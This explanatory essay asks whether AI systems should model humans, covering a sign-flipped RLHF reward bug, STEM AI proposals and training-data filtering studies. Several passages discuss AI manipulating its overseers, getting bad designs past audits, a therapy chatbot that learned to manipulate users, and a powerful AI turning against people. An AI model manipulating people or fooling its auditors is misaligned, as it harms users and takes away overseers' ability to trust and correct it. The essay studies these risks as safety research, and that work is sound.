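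OpenAI reported a real case later that year. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which a language model learned to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. Training followed the usual RLHF method, with human labellers choosing the best of four continuations and a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because the penalty is part of the reward and turns into a bonus for drifting. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for that term. Training therefore maximised

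$$-\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

and the model learned to write fluent text with the lowest possible score. The labellers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage. The paper calls the result "maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggest giving every labeller a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to halt a production line.

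The bug had this effect because the score contained information about what people most wanted to avoid. If the score had measured the validity of proofs, the same bug would have produced invalid proofs. The actual bug did little damage, since the model only wrote text and anyone who read a sample would have noticed. Such a bug would be more worrying in a system powerful enough to do serious harm before anyone looked.

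Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, applies the idea to outcomes worse than human extinction. If an AI contains an exact description of human values, V, it differs by only a minus sign from an AI that maximises −V. Yudkowsky wants early AI designs to differ by much more than that from any design that would seek an outcome worse than extinction.

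He doesn't think developers can keep a powerful AI as far from ordinary catastrophe as from fates worse than death. Most simple goals, pursued without limit, would kill everyone, so an AI powerful enough to save the world is always close to one that would destroy it. Similarly, he says, a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close in design to one that gives −34, and engineers simply have to prevent the error. But to produce a fate worse than death, an AI has to be able to pick one out from all the other ways the world could go, which is a much smaller target, so he thinks developers can stay well away from it.

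Suppose an AI gives a good future a score of 10, extinction 0 and some worse fate −1,000. If the signs of these scores are flipped, the worse fate scores 1,000, and the AI will try to bring it about. If its developers had instead taught it to give 0 to extinction and everything worse, the AI with flipped scores would still cause a catastrophe, but it would have no reason to prefer the worst one.

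Yudkowsky also considers adding a decoy term to V that makes the worst possible event the appearance of a certain meaningless number on a piece of paper. An AI whose sign flipped would then fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing that number. He rejects this because a correctly working AI would notice that the paper was dangerous only because of the decoy term, and so would have a reason to delete that term. He would rather build an AI that never learns human values in full and that avoids all side effects except those its operators permit.

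Readers of the page raise two objections. The first is that an AI that gives extinction and worse fates the same score wouldn't prefer extinction if it had to choose between them, and it wouldn't help a severely ill person who begged to die. The second is that it may be impossible to learn what people value without learning what they don't, because value is a comparison. For example, to learn whether someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that with being in pain. This second objection is especially serious for today's chatbots, since every comparison that trains a reward model includes an option that someone rejected. Yudkowsky's single label for all terrible outcomes would work only if labellers never had to rank those outcomes against each other.

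### Manipulation, threats and simulated minds

A good psychological model would also make it easier for an AI to break into secure systems, hide what it is doing or manipulate people, because it could predict what they would overlook and how they would react. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues went from modelling users to manipulating them under ordinary training, but it was rewarded for users' approval. An AI rewarded for correct protein structures would have no such incentive, so the argument matters for it only if its training gave it a goal that people would want to stop it from pursuing.

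If an AI cares about people and knows exactly what they value, someone who wants something from it can threaten to bring about whatever it ranks lowest. Arbital adds that such an AI has already identified the most effective threat against itself. Nobody could threaten a theorem prover this way. Threats would also be pointless against an AI that was known never to give in, but developers might fail to build one.

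Kumar and Garrabrant's last two concerns apply if an AI models people in so much detail that it creates something like a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for mistreating simulated beings that matter morally, for example because they can feel pain. A detailed model of a person might matter morally for the same reasons people do. It might also contain something that pursues goals of its own, since one way to predict a planner is to search through possible planners. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling adds only slightly to this second risk.

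Both concerns depend heavily on how the model works. A reward model that gives each answer a number seems very different from a simulated person, whereas Wentworth's imagined simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain those people. If these were the only considerations, a crude model of people would be safer than an extremely detailed one.

### What an AI can do without knowing about people

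The main objection to leaving out human models is that the resulting AI might not be much use. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how people would get from an AI that proves theorems, or builds things atom by atom, to a better future. Handing such a powerful tool to a few people, or to everyone, wouldn't guarantee that their values are realised.

Written objectives also tend to leave out things people care about. If the transit designer minimises average journey time, for example, it may leave an outlying district without a station. Developers increasingly deal with this by giving vague instructions and letting the AI work out what people mean, which requires a model of those people. Without one, somebody has to write down everything that matters, which is impractical for a city, though it may be practical for a theorem that mathematicians can state in a formal language.

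Even tasks that seem unrelated to people contain some information about them. A collection of puzzles, for example, contains information about its designers, especially if they chose the puzzles to resemble human problems. An AI may also perform better if it copies parts of human thinking, and those parts may be hard to separate from human preferences.

### Does the task or the training bring people in?

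Garrabrant discussed these problems in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much an AI models people, and argued that an AI's position on it depends mostly on its task and much less on whether people provide the feedback in training. If people grade an AI's answers to physics problems by whether they are correct, the AI has little to learn about the graders. An AI that sells things has to learn about its customers however its developers train it.

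Garrabrant replied that many safety methods ask people to judge the AI's reasoning as well as its answers. An answer can be correct by a standard that doesn't depend on people, but nobody has a similar standard for good reasoning. The AI therefore learns a good deal about how the graders think from their judgements. Shah said he hadn't appreciated this before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics AI ten times as much information about people, but a marketing AI only about 1% more, and stressed that he had made up these numbers.

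Garrabrant had also changed his mind about what made human modelling dangerous. He had mainly worried that an AI might slip from modelling people into manipulating them. Now he worried more that people inspecting the AI would struggle to tell which it was doing. He thought 20 years of work might let researchers distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models people for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them. If he is right, developers could enforce a ban on all thinking about people but not a ban on manipulation alone. Shah agreed that oversight gets harder when an AI's thinking is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about it.

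An AI that gets no human feedback on its reasoning has to find its own way to reason, through something like a long process of evolution, and may end up thinking in ways people can't follow. Giving it that feedback carries a different risk, because the AI then learns about the people who oversee it. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk was greater, and wanted researchers to study both.

Shah thought that an AI without human models would be safer than one with them if it were only somewhat smarter than people, but more frightening if it were vastly smarter. Such an AI might want more resources and therefore have reason to study the outside world, including people. It could then learn about them very quickly and turn against them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such an AI forever. An audience member suggested that it might not need to know about people, because an AI that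 understood agents in general could attack whoever was running it.

Shah and Garrabrant both doubted that people could solve the larger problem of AI safety with systems that don't model humans. Shah thought the usual approach, with human oversight, was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every approach, so he put more value on one whose risks nobody had explored. Shah did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, a change developers could make without any new safety technique.

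### The behaviorist genie and STEM AI

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a restricted AI of this kind. A genie, in Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one that models minds in no more detail than a list of approved models allows. It might understand materials and machines very well but its programmers only crudely. The restriction is meant to keep the AI from manipulating its programmers, simulating beings that matter morally, or reasoning about distant alien intelligences. The AI should also find it harder to improve itself, since it would know less about minds in general.

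Yudkowsky describes two ways to build an AI that limits how it models people. The first is an AI that detects when a problem is turning into a problem about minds, and then uses only approved models. Its designers would need a test that certifies that a calculation is not a person. The AI would also have to recognise every case in which it was modelling people, including when it modelled something that people had partly caused, such as a market price. The second is an AI that has fixed, well-understood algorithms and cannot improve itself, and whose designers approve each new subject it may think about. If it asked to start on a new subject every second, it would make 86,400 requests a day, and at one minute per check, 60 people would have to be on duty around the clock.

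Yudkowsky considers not modeling people one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer while leaving it able to do something important. The AI would still need most other safety measures. A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability for safety. The commenter also thinks that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

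In 2020, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a similar proposal that he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not modeling anything else. Another reason he gives for leaving people out is that a model that has to represent agents may be more likely to become one.

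Hubinger doesn't think that keeping an AI from modeling people is enough to make it safe. A sufficiently powerful AI could still have goals that put it in conflict with people, and even one that modeled only its own problems might build another AI that modeled the rest of the world. The restricted AI also couldn't help with research on aligning AI with human values, because its safety would depend on never modeling people. It might therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without making that AI any safer. He suggests this would matter less if people used the restricted AI for projects that could help with alignment, such as emulating a human brain on a computer.

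### "Very well" or not at all

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model humans either very well or not at all, depending on whether human modelling is a good idea. They therefore suggest that developers decide early whether to do it.

This isn't convincing as a claim about accuracy alone. In the transit example, suppose a little information about the auditors leaks to the AI, so that 10% of its bad designs pass instead of 5%. An approved design is still good 93% of the time. The audit loses its value gradually as the AI's knowledge grows, so a small leak does only a little harm. Partial knowledge can also be better for people than full knowledge or none. Bergemann and colleagues' buyers did best when the seller could sort them only roughly, and De Peuter and Kaski's assistants provided most of their benefit even when they made the same crude assumption about every user.

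A very accurate model isn't necessarily safe either. The AI that always passes the audit predicts its auditors' approval perfectly. Developers would also have to get the AI to act on people's actual preferences to do human modelling "very well" in a way that answers Kumar and Garrabrant's worries, and better prediction doesn't guarantee that it will.

The claim makes more sense as advice about safety plans. A developer can rely on an AI not knowing how to fool people, or on it understanding what they want and caring about it. An AI with a moderately good human model might be unsuitable for either plan, because it could know enough to get a bad design approved but not enough to notice that the design would ruin a neighbourhood. This is a reason to commit to one plan, though Shah's scale suggests that few systems will be at either end.

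### Models that learn from human text

Kumar and Garrabrant hoped that researchers could make advanced AI less likely to develop models of humans by default. They thought an AI trained in virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop them than one trained on text and video made by people. The leading general-purpose models have since been trained on enormous amounts of human text, so they start out with the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out.

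Narrow models are still an option for some scientific tasks. Shah and Garrabrant discussed AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and programs that master the board game Go by playing against themselves. Shah doubted that developers could produce good scientific reasoning in general this way, because learning reasoning from people is much easier than rediscovering it.

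For general models, developers could try to remove the unwanted knowledge. Removing it after training works poorly, because it usually remains in the network and a little more training brings it back. Recent experiments instead filtered the training data so that the model never learned the material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler filter, used for the last part of training, removed such documents only if a small classifier also flagged them. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the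 missing material, using 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas others have undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder, and the model never learned to predict the hidden token. An ordinary model could have predicted medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was only about 1/30.

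The model trained on token-filtered data did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not get noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging for using it on much larger commercial models.

Filtering knowledge of people out of training data would be far harder than filtering out knowledge of medicine or pathogens. Those subjects have their own vocabulary, and most documents don't mention them. But novels, product reviews and forum arguments reveal what people want and how they choose, and so does a physics textbook whose author anticipates readers' mistakes. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. A model could presumably learn about people from similar fragments, and a filter strict enough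 to prevent this would leave very little text.

A filtered model can also acquire knowledge during use. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the text they were given, such as search results. A model that had somehow learned nothing about people would start learning about them in its first conversation with one.

Developers filter much more narrowly in practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate passages, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the training data of a new language model. This limits what the model knows about particular individuals, but not about people in general. The developers then gave the model safety training on the principles they wanted it to follow, which it could hardly understand without that general knowledge.

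Filtering might work better if the aim were only to hide how evaluators check an AI's answers, because testing and grading AI systems is a limited subject, more like medicine than human nature. Neither filtering experiment tested this.

Removing knowledge from a model also may not make it easier to control. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. But they cite earlier work in which removing toxic language from the training data made it harder to teach a model how to respond to toxic requests. Removing knowledge of people may have a similar effect to removing toxic language, because a model that can't predict what upsets people can't easily learn to avoid it.

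Developers can also combine the two kinds of AI. A chemist could describe a problem to a chatbot, which would pass it to a protein model that does not model people, and a laboratory could then test the predicted structure. The audit of that structure would have the independence Kumar and Garrabrant want. But the chatbot would still choose which proteins to submit and how to describe the results to the chemist.
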